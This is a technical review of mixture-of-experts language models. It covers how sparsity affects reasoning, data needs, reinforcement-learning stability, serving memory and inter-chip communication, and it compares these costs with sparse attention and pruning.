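The pattern persisted when Nakamura and colleagues doubled the number of layers or removed GSM8K problems and close imitations from the training text. They also found it in a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code. But they trained every model in the main comparison with the same peak learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. In their tests, a lower learning rate improved mathematics performance at equal loss, and Tian and colleagues found that the best rate depends on the architecture. The shared learning rate might therefore explain part of the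 gap.

Abnar and colleagues found that, at equal loss, their sparse and dense models did about equally well on language understanding and world knowledge, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, where the answer has to come from a passage in the question. They suggested that this might be because sparser models use less computation per token, and that the gap might shrink in larger training runs, where the best models have more active parameters.

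Nakamura's group may have reached a different conclusion from Jelassi's because it tested a wider range of designs. Jelassi's group always used two active experts and mostly compared MoE models with dense ones, while Nakamura's group varied the number of active experts and tested models with up to 256 experts. A gap that appears mainly in very sparse models would be easier to see in Nakamura's study.

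Sparse models also appear to make better use of their compute. Later layers of a deep network often contribute little. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), an MoE model with 7 billion total and 1 billion active parameters scored 0.94 on a measure of how useful its layers are, compared with 0.81 for a dense model with 1 billion parameters. Counting active parameters alone may therefore understate how much useful work a sparse model does per token.

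### Tokens per parameter

In experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for the 125 billion tokens used. Going by the dimensions in the paper, their widest models had roughly 7 billion parameters with 16 experts and 52 billion with 128, and the larger one had only 2.4 tokens per parameter. With more experts, each one learns from a smaller share of the text. Trivia scores still improved as the total parameter count rose, presumably because storing facts depends more on the number of parameters than on the amount of training each one gets.

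Too little text per parameter can't fully explain the result, because models with more active experts still did better at the same ratio of text to parameters. But the shortage makes the result less discouraging for sparsity. Nakamura and colleagues note that a larger body of text could shift the best design for reasoning towards sparser models.

Kimi K2 was trained on about 15 tokens per parameter, near the peak in these small experiments. Kimi K3 would need 56 trillion tokens to reach 20 per parameter. It is unclear whether the same ratio applies to models this large or to different training data.

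The kind of training text also matters. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model with 16 experts on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, its trivia score rose from 28% to 54%, but its GSM8K score rose only from 32% to 36%. They attribute the difference to the additional text, which was mostly general web pages with little mathematics.

### When the text runs out

Tian and colleagues found that, even apart from reasoning, sparse models do best with more text than dense models for the same compute. A developer who doesn't have enough text can repeat it, but repetition hurts sparse models more than dense ones.

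Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained dense and MoE models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. For each size, they fixed the total number of training tokens and varied how much of the text was unique. For example, one model might train on all its text once, and another on an eighth as much text eight times.

Dense models with 80 million parameters handled about eight repeats of their training data. The MoE models' performance began to drop at four repeats and fell quickly after that. They still beat the dense models at 16 repeats but did worse at 32. Repetition hurt sparser models more, and the damage depended on total parameters rather than active ones. The results were similar for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

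The researchers also found a likely cause. A tenth of the way through training, the router was sending 60% of test tokens to the same first-choice expert as at the previous checkpoint, and by the end it was sending over 95%. Each expert therefore sees much the same part of the text on every pass and can start to memorise it. Removing a single expert also did more damage after training on repeated text, especially in models with many experts.

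Dropout, an old technique that randomly sets some of a network's intermediate results to zero during training, reduced the problem a lot. With enough dropout, MoE models beat dense ones even when the data was repeated more than 64 times. But strong dropout made models worse when there was little repetition, and no method fully matched training on unique text. Mixing repeated academic papers with fresh web text also helped, but mixing repeated code with web text did not.

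These findings cast some doubt on the coding results of Nakamura and colleagues, who repeated their Python text four times because earlier research had found this safe for dense models. But the MoE models of Jha and colleagues began to degrade at four repeats, so overfitting may have contributed to the poor results of the sparsest coding models. Overfitting is less likely to explain the mathematics results, because Nakamura and colleagues drew that text from a larger collection.

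A shortage of text would therefore reduce the savings from sparsity well before it eliminated them. It is uncertain how soon that happens in large models. The largest model in these experiments had 8.5 billion total parameters, and performance tended to suffer after fewer repeats in larger and sparser models. But developers usually repeat only some of their text, such as encyclopedia articles, and can create new text with other models.

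### Can longer reasoning make up for less compute per token?

A model can spread a calculation over many tokens by writing out its reasoning. Each intermediate result becomes part of the input for the next token, so the number of steps is no longer limited by the number of layers. A sparse model with a seventh as many active parameters as a dense model can write about seven times as many tokens with the same amount of arithmetic, although generating tokens also uses other resources.

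Abnar and colleagues tested this with Qwen1.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They varied the length of the models' answers to GSM8K problems by giving them shorter or longer example solutions. Accuracy rose roughly in line with answer length, and it rose faster for the one MoE model than the researchers would have expected from dense models with the same number of active parameters.

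This suggests that longer reasoning can make up for some of the missing compute, but one MoE model is weak evidence. It also had more total parameters than the dense models the researchers matched it with. Larger dense models also gained more from long answers, so the MoE model may have gained more simply because it was more capable.

Nakamura and colleagues tried two other ways of improving reasoning. They had each model answer every GSM8K question 128 times and took the most common answer, and they separately trained the models with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised scores without removing the decline in the sparsest models. Taking more answers gradually reduced the decline in models with eight active experts but made it worse in those with two.

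Neither experiment is a good test of long reasoning. Taking 128 separate answers gives a model more attempts, but doesn't let one attempt build on another. The answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than modern reasoning models can write. Nakamura and colleagues also took a model trained with two active experts and activated more experts after training. That sometimes improved single answers, but two experts still gave the best results when the model answered many times.

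A model can also add steps by sending each token through the same layers several times. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares a looped model with 1.3 billion total parameters to an ordinary MoE model with 2.9 billion, both trained with the same amount of compute. With four or five passes, the looped model matched the larger one on reasoning tests but did worse overall. This fits the idea that reasoning depends more on computation and knowledge more on total parameters. The comparison includes no dense model, so it doesn't show whether looping would close the gap between sparse and dense designs.

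### Why reinforcement learning can collapse

Developers now improve reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens in good answers more likely and those in bad answers less likely. Usually, an inference engine generates the answers quickly, and a separate training engine then processes the same text and adjusts the model's parameters.

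Both engines use the same parameters, but they add and round numbers slightly differently. In a dense model, this changes the probability of each token only a little. In an MoE model, two experts may have almost equal scores at the cutoff, say 0.30001 and 0.30000. A rounding difference can reverse their order, so the training engine runs an expert that wasn't used to generate the answer and may then adjust that expert.

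Training algorithms correct for differences between the current model and the version that wrote the text by taking the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each token. If a token had a probability of 50% when it was written and has 20% now, the ratio is 0.4. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that the usual training objective is an approximation that works only while the two versions stay close. Changes in routing make the approximation more likely to fail.

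In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch between the inference and training engines for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model with about 3 billion active parameters. They had the model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine, then ran the answers through the training engine. About 10% of router decisions differed between the engines, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. By a standard measure, the gap between the engines' token probabilities was 2.4 times as large as for a dense model with 8 billion parameters.

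Routing also changes because training changes the router. Developers often use one batch of answers for several updates, and by the last update the router may pick different experts for the same text. *PR2* (2026) calls this router drift, and it would happen even if the two engines produced identical results.

Ma and colleagues address this by recording which experts the inference engine picked and making the training engine use the same ones. The training engine still calculates how much weight each expert gets, so the router can keep learning. An earlier form of this routing replay recorded the training engine's choices instead, which dealt with drift between updates but not with differences between the engines.

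The researchers compared their method with two alternatives, GSPO and TIS, using the GRPO algorithm as the baseline. GSPO corrects for changes in the probability of a whole answer instead of each token, and TIS limits the size of each token's correction. The table gives each method's best average score on four mathematics tests over up to 180 training steps.

| Starting model and updates per batch | Method | Best score | Collapse |
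|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 updates | GRPO | 48.8 | Step 120 |
| | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| | GRPO with replay | 68.1 | None |
| | GSPO with replay | 69.0 | None |
| Fine-tuned, 1 update | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| | GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| | GRPO with replay | 71.8 | None |
| Base model, 1 update | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| | GRPO with TIS | 69.2 | None |
| | GRPO with replay | 70.7 | None |

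Replay prevented collapse in every setting, but other methods achieved much of the improvement without it. GSPO did nearly as well with eight updates per batch, as did TIS when training started from the base model. Small differences between the stable methods may be due to chance, since each score is the best result from a single run.

Replay also worked on software engineering tasks, where the baseline collapsed after about 90 steps and replay raised the best score from 31.8% to 38.6%. Replay halved the distance between the two engines, to nearly the dense model's level, and increased the time per token by about 3.5%.

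However, *PR2* points out that replaying the old choice of experts may prevent training from reaching experts that the router would pick after later updates. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) instead gives less weight to tokens whose routing has changed. This needs careful tuning, because giving these tokens too little weight removes useful training signals and slows learning.

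Instability thus looks like a solvable engineering problem. But Ma and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on MoE models, so we can't tell from their results whether a sparse model gains as much reasoning ability as a dense one from the same amount of reinforcement learning.

### What strong sparse models can and can't settle

Kimi K3's reported results suggest that sparsity does not seriously limit reasoning. The model uses fewer than 2% of its routed experts for each token, yet Moonshot claims top-level results in reasoning, long coding tasks and work with software tools, after reinforcement learning in several of these areas. According to *Kimi K3*, the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beats the other open and closed models in the comparison.

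These are the company's own evaluations, but they are hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of the small experiments. Very sparse models can reason well, and developers can train them with reinforcement learning at large scale. A weaker objection remains, that a denser model trained with the same compute might have reasoned even better.

K3's results can't show whether the savings carry over, because K3 differs from its competitors in training data, compute and methods as well as in architecture. Comparing it with K2 wouldn't isolate the effect of sparsity either, because Moonshot changed much else at the same time. Closed laboratories publish too little to settle the question.

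Many developers of large open models choose sparse designs, which is some evidence that any loss in reasoning is worth accepting. These developers care about reasoning and can run private comparisons, but they also choose sparse models because such models are cheaper to train and run. K3 is compatible with both views, because Moonshot also gave it far more active parameters than K2, which should help if reasoning depends on compute per token.

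## What does sparsity cost in memory, communication and engineering?

Sparse models save arithmetic, but every expert still takes up memory, and the chips holding the experts must keep sending tokens to one another. Developers pay for chips by the hour, so they lose part of the saving whenever a chip waits for parameters or tokens. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, calculated that the best models for a real cluster leave 91.5% to 96.3% of their parameters idle for each token. The best idle share was over 98% when they counted only arithmetic. Better software and larger groups of linked chips recover some of the loss.

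### A batch of tokens on 64 chips

Suppose 64 chips serve Kimi K3, and each holds 14 of the 896 experts in every layer. At each step, they produce one new token for each of 4,096 requests, or 64 per chip. The chip handling a request runs attention and the router, then sends copies of the token to the chips that hold the 16 experts the router selected. Those chips run the experts and send back the results, and the first chip adds them up. Engineers call this exchange all-to-all communication, because any chip may have to send to any other. It happens in 92 layers for every token K3 generates.

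Memory capacity limits how much data the chips can hold, and memory bandwidth limits how fast they can read it. The links between chips limit how fast tokens move from one chip to another. If any of these is inadequate, the arithmetic units sit idle.

The other chips have to wait for the busiest one, as codepointer points out in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. In this example, each chip receives an average of 1,024 token copies per layer. Even if the router favours no expert, chance alone gives the busiest chip about 7% more than the average. With only 64 requests on the whole cluster, the average falls to 16 copies and the busiest chip gets about 60% more, so most chips spend much of their time waiting.

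### How many experts does a batch wake up?

To generate a token, a chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory. If several requests need the same parameters, the chip can read them once for the whole group. Requests to a dense model can share every read because they all need the same parameters, but requests to a sparse model share fewer because they need different experts.

If routing is random, a batch of B tokens uses on average 896 · (1 − (1 − 16/896)^B) of K3's experts in each layer. That is 16 experts for one token, 613 for 64 tokens, and all 896 for several thousand. In practice, tokens on similar subjects tend to share experts, so 64 related requests would probably use fewer than 613.

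SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, lists K3's storage formats on its page *Kimi K3*. The routed experts use 4-bit numbers, with one scaling factor per 32 numbers, so each expert takes up 17.5 MB. Moonshot did not compress the attention or the shared experts this way. If everything outside the routed experts uses 16-bit numbers, the 55 billion parameters that always run take up 110 GB. The table compares K3 with a dense model that has the same number of active parameters, 104 billion, in the same mix of formats.

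| Requests at once | Experts read per layer | Tokens per expert read | K3 reads per step | K3 reads per token | Dense model reads per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 136 GB | 136 GB | 136 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 1.7 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 4,096 | 896 | 73 | 1,560 GB | 0.38 GB | 0.03 GB |

With 64 requests, K3 reads eight times as much as the dense model but does the same amount of arithmetic. It processes fewer than two tokens with each expert it reads.

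Larger batches solve this problem, because arithmetic eventually takes longer than reading. An Nvidia B200 chip can do 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and read about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it can do about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 208 billion FLOP in both models. The dense model therefore needs a batch of about 180 requests to keep the arithmetic units busy, and K3 needs about 2,100. With 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast, both thresholds double.

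But a dense model with 104 billion parameters would be much weaker than K3. Tian and colleagues measured a sevenfold saving in a small MoE model. If the same factor held for K3, an equally good dense model would have 728 billion parameters and read about 950 GB per step. For a single request, it would read seven times as much as K3 and so be seven times slower. With 64 requests, it would be slightly faster than K3. With 4,096, arithmetic would take most of the time and K3 would again be seven times faster.

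K3 is fast with a single request but poor value, because its owner has to pay for over 1.5 TB of fast memory to serve one person. Doing less arithmetic saves money only when thousands of requests share that memory.

This problem mainly affects text generation. When a model processes a long prompt, thousands of tokens pass through each layer together, so even one request can use nearly all the experts efficiently.

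### Eight chips are too few

A service may run out of memory before it has enough requests. In *Kimi K3*, SemiAnalysis reports that the model doesn't fit on a machine with eight B200 chips. This is consistent with the figures above, since the parameters take up about 1.56 TB and the eight chips have about 1.43 TB of usable memory.

The model does fit on eight of the newer B300 chips, but the remaining memory can hold the stored results that attention needs for only 3.25 million tokens of earlier text. SemiAnalysis replayed recorded coding sessions in which the median turn had 142,000 tokens of input. Throughput rose until the machine was serving about eight requests at once. Beyond that, there was not enough memory to keep the stored results for every request, and some were evicted. The chips could have reused stored results for 95% of the input, but the share they reused fell below 10%,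 and they had to process the rest again.

Eight requests is far below the 2,100 needed to keep the arithmetic units busy while the model writes. The way the test divided the model may explain some of this gap. By codepointer's figures, K3's growing context store takes 27 KiB per token, so 3.25 million tokens should need only about 90 GB. Eight B300 chips have several times that left after loading the parameters. Each chip may have kept its own copy of the context, a known drawback of splitting this kind of attention across chips. A larger group of chips, such as the 64 or more that Moonshot recommends, could hold many more requests with a better layout.

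A small company can download K3's parameters for free, but it needs a lot of hardware and customers to run the model cheaply.

### The cost of sending tokens

In each of 92 layers, K3 sends every token to 16 experts as a list of 3,584 numbers, and each expert returns a list of the same length. If the chips send 8-bit numbers out and 16-bit results back, the traffic is about 16 MB per token. For 4,096 requests on 64 chips, each chip has to send about 1 GB per step.

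The time this exchange takes depends on the links between chips. Sarkar and colleagues used machines with eight B200 chips each. By their figures, a chip can send up to 900 GB per second to the others in its machine but only 50 GB per second to other machines. The exchange would take about 1.1 milliseconds per step if all 64 chips had the faster links, but about 18 milliseconds if they were split across eight machines. The step's arithmetic takes about 6 milliseconds at full speed, so the slower links would leave the chips idle most of the time. Engineers can cut the 18 milliseconds by more than half if they send one copy of a token to each machine and distribute it from there, but the exchange would still take longer than the arithmetic.

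SemiAnalysis derived a formula for this problem. Apart from a small correction for tokens that don't need to travel, the time an expert layer spends on communication divided by the time it spends on arithmetic is

P · F / (6 · m · B)

where P is the number of bytes sent per number, there and back, F is the chip's arithmetic speed, m is the inner width of an expert, and B is the speed of the links. For K3 on B200 chips, it gives 0.41 with the fast links and 7.3 with the slow ones. If the ratio is below 1, good software can in principle hide all the communication behind arithmetic.

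Activating more experts increases both communication and arithmetic, so the formula includes neither the number of experts nor the number active per token. It does include the inner width, and communication takes a larger share of the time when experts are narrower. Tian and colleagues found that fairly narrow experts give the lowest loss for a given amount of arithmetic, but such a design may run slowly on a cluster. SemiAnalysis thinks this is why several recent open models, including K3, have an inner width of 3,072. Kimi K2's experts had a width of 2,048.

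### Turning FLOP into days on a cluster

Training avoids the problem of small batches. In Sarkar and colleagues' main calculation, each step covers about 2 million tokens, so every expert gets plenty of them. But training takes much more memory per parameter than running the finished model. Common methods use about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its gradient and the running averages that guide its adjustment, compared with about half a byte per parameter in K3's finished experts. Communication also remains a problem.

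Sarkar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, wanted to know which sparse model would reach the lowest loss in a fixed number of days on a fixed set of chips. They started by training about 150 MoE models with 0.1 to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion total parameters, using at most 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP each. The formula they fitted is

L = 8.46 / N^0.105 + 88.3 / D^0.207 + 0.183 / (1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712 / ((1 − S)^0.557 · N^0.170 · G^0.951) + 0.313

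where N is the number of total parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of parameters that are idle for each token. G is the width of a dense model's feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert. The first two terms are the loss from having too few parameters and too little text. The next two are the price of sparsity, and finer experts reduce the second of them.

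For a model with 330 billion total parameters, 95.6% of them idle, trained on 1.42 trillion tokens with G = 4, the terms are 0.525, 0.270, 0.270, 0.012 and 0.313, which add up to 1.39. The formula fits the data closely, but the data determine only the exponents of D and G individually. Different combinations of the other constants fit almost equally well, so the split between the terms is uncertain.

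A sparser model can have more total parameters for the same amount of arithmetic. In the formula, the benefit of these extra parameters outweighs the harm from sparsity throughout the range Sarkar and colleagues studied. If only FLOP mattered, the best model would be the sparsest one they allowed.

To turn FLOP into time, they used the cluster's utilisation, which is the share of its peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful work:

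utilisation = 6 · active parameters · tokens per step / (time per step · number of chips · peak speed per chip)

The useful compute a cluster delivers is the product of its number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation. The main calculation also includes a factor for time lost to failures and interruptions, which is set to 1. A dense or mildly sparse model may have twice the utilisation of a very sparse one, in which case it gets twice as much useful compute from the same chips in the same time.

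Sarkar and colleagues estimated the time per step from the measured times of matrix multiplications, attention and communication on B200 machines. Their program adds up these times for a given model, along with the time chips spend waiting for one another. It tries many ways of dividing the work over the chips and keeps the fastest one that fits in memory. Compared with real training runs on 32 to 512 chips, its predictions of utilisation were off by 9% to 13% on average, depending on the size of the model.

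### Where the best sparsity ends up

One of their examples uses 32 chips for five days, which is enough for a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP if utilisation is at least 10.6%. Counting only FLOP, the best model leaves 98.5% of its parameters idle, but models with more than 96% idle run too slowly on this cluster to finish the planned training in time. The best model for the cluster reaches a loss 0.031 lower than the 98.5% model would in the same five days. By their formula, the sparser model would need roughly 1.5 times as much hardware to match that loss.

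For larger clusters, Sarkar and colleagues varied the number of chips from 128 to 1,024 and the training time from 10 to 40 days. The best models used 3.7% to 8.5% of their parameters for each token, compared with 1.5% in the FLOP-only example, and this share showed no trend as budgets grew. The best models for larger clusters had more active parameters, up to 58 billion, rather than greater sparsity.

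A.X K2 (4.8% of parameters active) and Kimi K3 (3.7%) fall within that range, and Kimi K2 (3.1%) is just below it. The match may be a coincidence, since these companies used other hardware and software, but it is consistent with the small change in sparsity between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

Coarser experts also suit the cluster better. In most of the calculations, the best G was 4, which is about 3 by Tian and colleagues' definition of granularity. They found a best value of about 12 when they counted only FLOP. By their definition, K3's granularity is 4.7, down from 7 in K2.

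In the main calculation, with 256 chips for 20 days, the model with the lowest loss had a utilisation of 12.4%. A coarser and less sparse model did 58% more useful arithmetic in the same time but ended with a higher loss. Sparsity can therefore be worth having even when it leaves the chips idle more often.

A utilisation of 12.4% is low compared with the around 40% that Meta reported for its largest dense Llama 3 model in 2024. If a dense model reached 40% on the Amazon cluster, a sevenfold saving in FLOP would shrink to a saving of about 2.2 times in chip time. This is a rough estimate, because Sarkar and colleagues didn't train dense models, and their fairly basic software left out several optimisations that specialists use for MoE models. But it shows how much of the saving predicted by a scaling law can be lost in practice. Closed laboratories rarely publish their utilisation, so outsiders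 can't tell how much of the saving they keep.

### Four models as a check

Sarkar and colleagues also trained four of the models their method had ranked, each on more than 200 billion tokens. The speeds in the table are each model's utilisation relative to that of the fastest of the four.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Idle share | G | Predicted speed | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
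| 250 billion | 8.5 billion | 96.6% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 126 billion | 5.6 billion | 95.6% | 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 66 billion | 8.5 billion | 87.2% | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 66 billion | 7.3 billion | 88.9% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The program ranked the speeds correctly but overestimated how much the sparsest models would slow down. The 250-billion-parameter model has the same G and the same number of active parameters as the 66-billion-parameter model in the third row, but nearly four times as many total parameters. The program predicted that the larger model would be 36% slower, but it was only 8% slower. If the program also overestimates the slowdown for other models, the best sparsity on a cluster is higher than the calculated range.

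The training runs confirmed that counting chip time can change which model does better. At equal FLOP, the 126-billion-parameter model had the lower loss until about 10^22 FLOP, when the 250-billion model caught up. At equal chip time, the 250-billion model took the lead much earlier because its coarser experts ran faster. The gap was small near the end, and there were no repeat runs. The 250-billion model was also the sparser of the two, so this result is evidence against very fine experts rather than against sparsity.

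### The best model for a fixed amount of memory

Some developers are also limited by memory, because their model has to fit on a particular machine. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Jan Ludziejewski and others, 2025) studies this case by fitting a scaling law to active parameters, the number of experts and the amount of training text. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the paper found that adding experts lowers the loss at a fixed amount of arithmetic per token but takes up more memory, which a FLOP budget doesn't measure. The best number of experts therefore depends on the memory available.

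Ludziejewski's group also argued that MoE models can be more memory-efficient than dense ones, because the computation they save can be used to train on more text. This is surprising, since sparse models are known for wasting memory.

The formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted gives a rough estimate of this effect. With a limit of 3 billion total parameters and a budget of 10^21 FLOP, a dense model can train on 56 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.28. Under the same limits, a model with one expert in eight active can train on about 350 billion tokens and reaches 2.19. With one in thirty active, it could train on over a trillion tokens, but the loss rises to 2.24 because the model uses too few parameters per token.

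The model with one expert in eight active would also need only about a sixth as much arithmetic to run as the dense one. But it needs six times as much training text, so a developer who is short of text gains less. If the budget were much smaller and the memory the same, the best dense model would not fill the memory, and a developer could use the spare room for experts.

### Smaller inputs and fuller chips

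Moonshot addressed several of these problems in Kimi K3, partly by compressing tokens before they reach the routed experts. According to *LatentMoE* (2026), compressing each token by a given factor reduces both the traffic between chips and the expert parameters each chip must load by the same factor. A developer can use the saving to activate more experts.

K2 sent 7,168 numbers to each of 8 experts. K3 sends half as many, 3,584, to each of 16, for the same total of 57,344, so Moonshot doubled the number of active experts without increasing the traffic per layer. According to SemiAnalysis's formula, however, this compression doesn't change the ratio of communication to arithmetic, because it reduces both. The ratio improves only because K3's experts are wider.

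The design also needed new safeguards during training. Codepointer explains that the compression, the expert and the expansion involve about four matrix multiplications in a row, which can make the numbers grow out of control. Moonshot rescales the experts' combined output before expanding it and uses a function inside each expert that keeps every intermediate result below 100. These steps take little computation, but finding them took engineering work, and a failed training run at this size is expensive.

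Moonshot also changed how it balances load across experts. The usual method raises or lowers an expert's correction by a small fixed amount after each step, however overloaded the expert is. With 896 experts, these corrections swing back and forth or take too long to settle. K3 instead uses Quantile Balancing, which calculates the correction directly. In a batch of 5,600 tokens, each expert should receive 100. For every token, the method compares the expert's score with the score needed to be among the top 16. It then sets the correction so that exactly 100 tokens would reach that threshold, and applies it to the next batch.

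The next batch contains different text, so the load is never exactly balanced. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) improved the calculation for batches spread over many chips, and the load became more even. The experiments used one model size and one run per setting, and they measured load balance but not training speed.

Moonshot's *MoonEP* software evens out the remaining imbalance by temporarily copying overloaded experts to other chips. If each chip starts with 64 tokens and each token goes to 16 experts, every chip processes exactly 1,024 token copies, however uneven the router's choices are. After each training step, the software adds what the copied experts have learned to the originals. By Moonshot's own assessment, planning the expert copies adds negligible overhead.

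For models in use, *EasyBalance* (2026) needs no copies. It runs small batches at different layers at the same time, so a chip with little to do for one layer can work on another. In the paper's tests, this raised chip utilisation by more than 40% in most cases. A gain that large shows that uneven load still wastes a lot of hardware in ordinary systems, and that part of the overhead measured today comes from the software rather than from sparsity itself.

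### Does dearer memory hurt sparse models?

The effect of memory prices depends on how many people use a model at once. When one copy of K3 serves 4,096 simultaneous requests, its parameters take up 0.38 GB per request. A context of 142,000 tokens takes up about 4 GB, ten times as much, and would take up the same amount in a dense model with the same attention. When memory becomes more expensive, such a service has more reason to shrink its stored contexts than to use fewer experts.

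When eight requests share the model, its parameters take up 195 GB per request, and nearly all the memory goes to experts. A memory shortage therefore raises the number of customers a provider needs before a very sparse model pays off. This favours large companies over small ones and pushes people who run models on their own machines towards smaller or denser designs.

Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits. With 16-bit numbers throughout, K3 would take up 5.6 TB instead of 1.56 TB. Moonshot adapted the model to 4-bit experts during the later stages of training, so that the compression would do less damage. This saving is hard to repeat because few bits are left to remove.

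### A limit that moves with the hardware

Sarkar and colleagues found that spreading experts over more chips made training faster up to the eight chips in one machine, but slower beyond that because chips in different machines communicate over a slower network. Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 chips at high speed and Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384, so developers can spread experts over many more chips before they need the slower network. The best level of sparsity would probably be higher on these systems, although Sarkar and colleagues did not test this.

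*UBEP* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing communication software wastes much of the speed of these large systems, even with fast links. The software makes the chips finish one phase of the exchange before starting the next, and they lose more time synchronizing with one another. Sparse models don't get the full benefit of each new generation of hardware until someone rewrites the software for it.

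New chips can also make the problem worse. In SemiAnalysis's formula, communication takes a larger share of the time when arithmetic gets faster and the links don't. If the next generation of chips did arithmetic three times as fast but kept today's fast links, the ratio for K3 would rise from 0.41 to 1.2, and software could no longer hide all the communication. Developers would then need faster links, wider experts or fewer bits per number to keep the savings they have now.

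## What do other kinds of sparsity add?

An MoE model saves compute by leaving most of its experts idle. Developers can also compare each token with only part of the earlier text, remove individual connections from the network, or store common phrases in a large table and read a few rows at a time. The first method, sparse attention, cuts the compute needed to process very long texts several-fold but saves almost nothing on short ones. Removing connections makes models smaller but doesn't reduce training compute much, and ordinary chips can't take full advantage of the missing connections. In an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek, a table of phrases saved about 8% of training compute on top of what the experts saved.

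### Attention over a million tokens

An ordinary attention layer compares each token with every earlier token, then adds up information from all of them, weighted by how well each one matches. The work therefore grows with the square of the text's length. A text of a million tokens has about 500 billion pairs to compare.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model whose attention layers use only 2,048 earlier tokens at each step. For a text of a million tokens, that would leave about 2 billion pairs of tokens, or one in 244 of the pairs that full attention would process. The million is an illustration, since DeepSeek trained the model on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, using low-precision numbers and little arithmetic, and the attention layer then processes the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. But the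 indexer still has to score every earlier token at each step, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length.

The saving depends on how much of the total work is attention. In a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, 60 layers and an attention width of 8,192, consulting one earlier token takes about 4 × 8,192 FLOP per layer, or 2 million FLOP across all 60 layers. Everything else takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 100 billion FLOP. The table shows billions of FLOP per new token, assuming that scoring a token takes a twentieth as much arithmetic as consulting it.

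| Earlier tokens | Full attention | 2,048 selected tokens | Indexer | Everything else | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | None |
| 50,000 | 98 | 4 | 5 | 100 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1,970 | 4 | 98 | 100 | 10-fold |

At a million tokens, the indexer does nearly as much arithmetic as the rest of the model. In this example, the total saving could not exceed 20-fold, however long the text was.

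DeepSeek reduced the indexer's work in its next generation of models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers compress each small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry and then select among the entries. If each group had four tokens, the indexer in the example would need 25 billion FLOP instead of 98 billion. Other layers compress much larger groups and consult all the entries. Both kinds also consult the most recent tokens uncompressed, because recent text tends to matter most and a token can't consult the others in its own group once they are compressed.

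With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored context, although it has more active parameters. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the reduction relative to full attention is larger. Part of the improvement comes from using fewer bits per number, which DeepSeek includes in its FLOP figure by counting all operations as 8-bit equivalents.

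### What sparse attention costs in quality

V3.2 provides the best evidence on quality because sparse attention was its only architectural change from its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek started from the finished parameters of V3.1-Terminus and first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens full attention would weight most heavily. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens.

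DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance from sparse attention on short or long texts, and users who compared answers from the sparse model and its predecessor rated them about equally. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. However, it had trained on nearly a trillion more tokens, which could have hidden a small loss from the sparse attention. A fairer comparison would have given the old model the same extra training with full attention.

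DeepSeek claims that V4 outperforms Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens of context. This shows that compressed attention can work well in a strong model, but V4 also differs from V3.2 in its training text, training algorithm and the connections between its layers.

Scaling experiments usually train on passages of a few thousand tokens, where attention takes up little of the compute, so sparse attention would barely change the compute multipliers they measure. Sparse attention matters more for models that write long chains of reasoning or work through large collections of files. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the compute that full attention requires as a limit on further gains from longer reasoning. If longer reasoning can make up for an MoE model's lower compute per token, sparse attention reduces the compute needed for that reasoning.

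### Removing connections

Unlike a router, which picks different experts for each token, pruning removes the same connections for every token. Developers set the parameters for those connections to zero and keep them there, so the finished model needs less memory as well as less arithmetic.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted the first scaling law for this kind of sparsity. They trained 48 language models and 112 image models, with up to 85 million parameters left after pruning. Each model started out dense. After a quarter of the training, they began to remove the parameters closest to zero, and they finished pruning at three quarters. Their formula is

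L = (a · (1 − S)^b + c) / N^d + (e / D)^f + g

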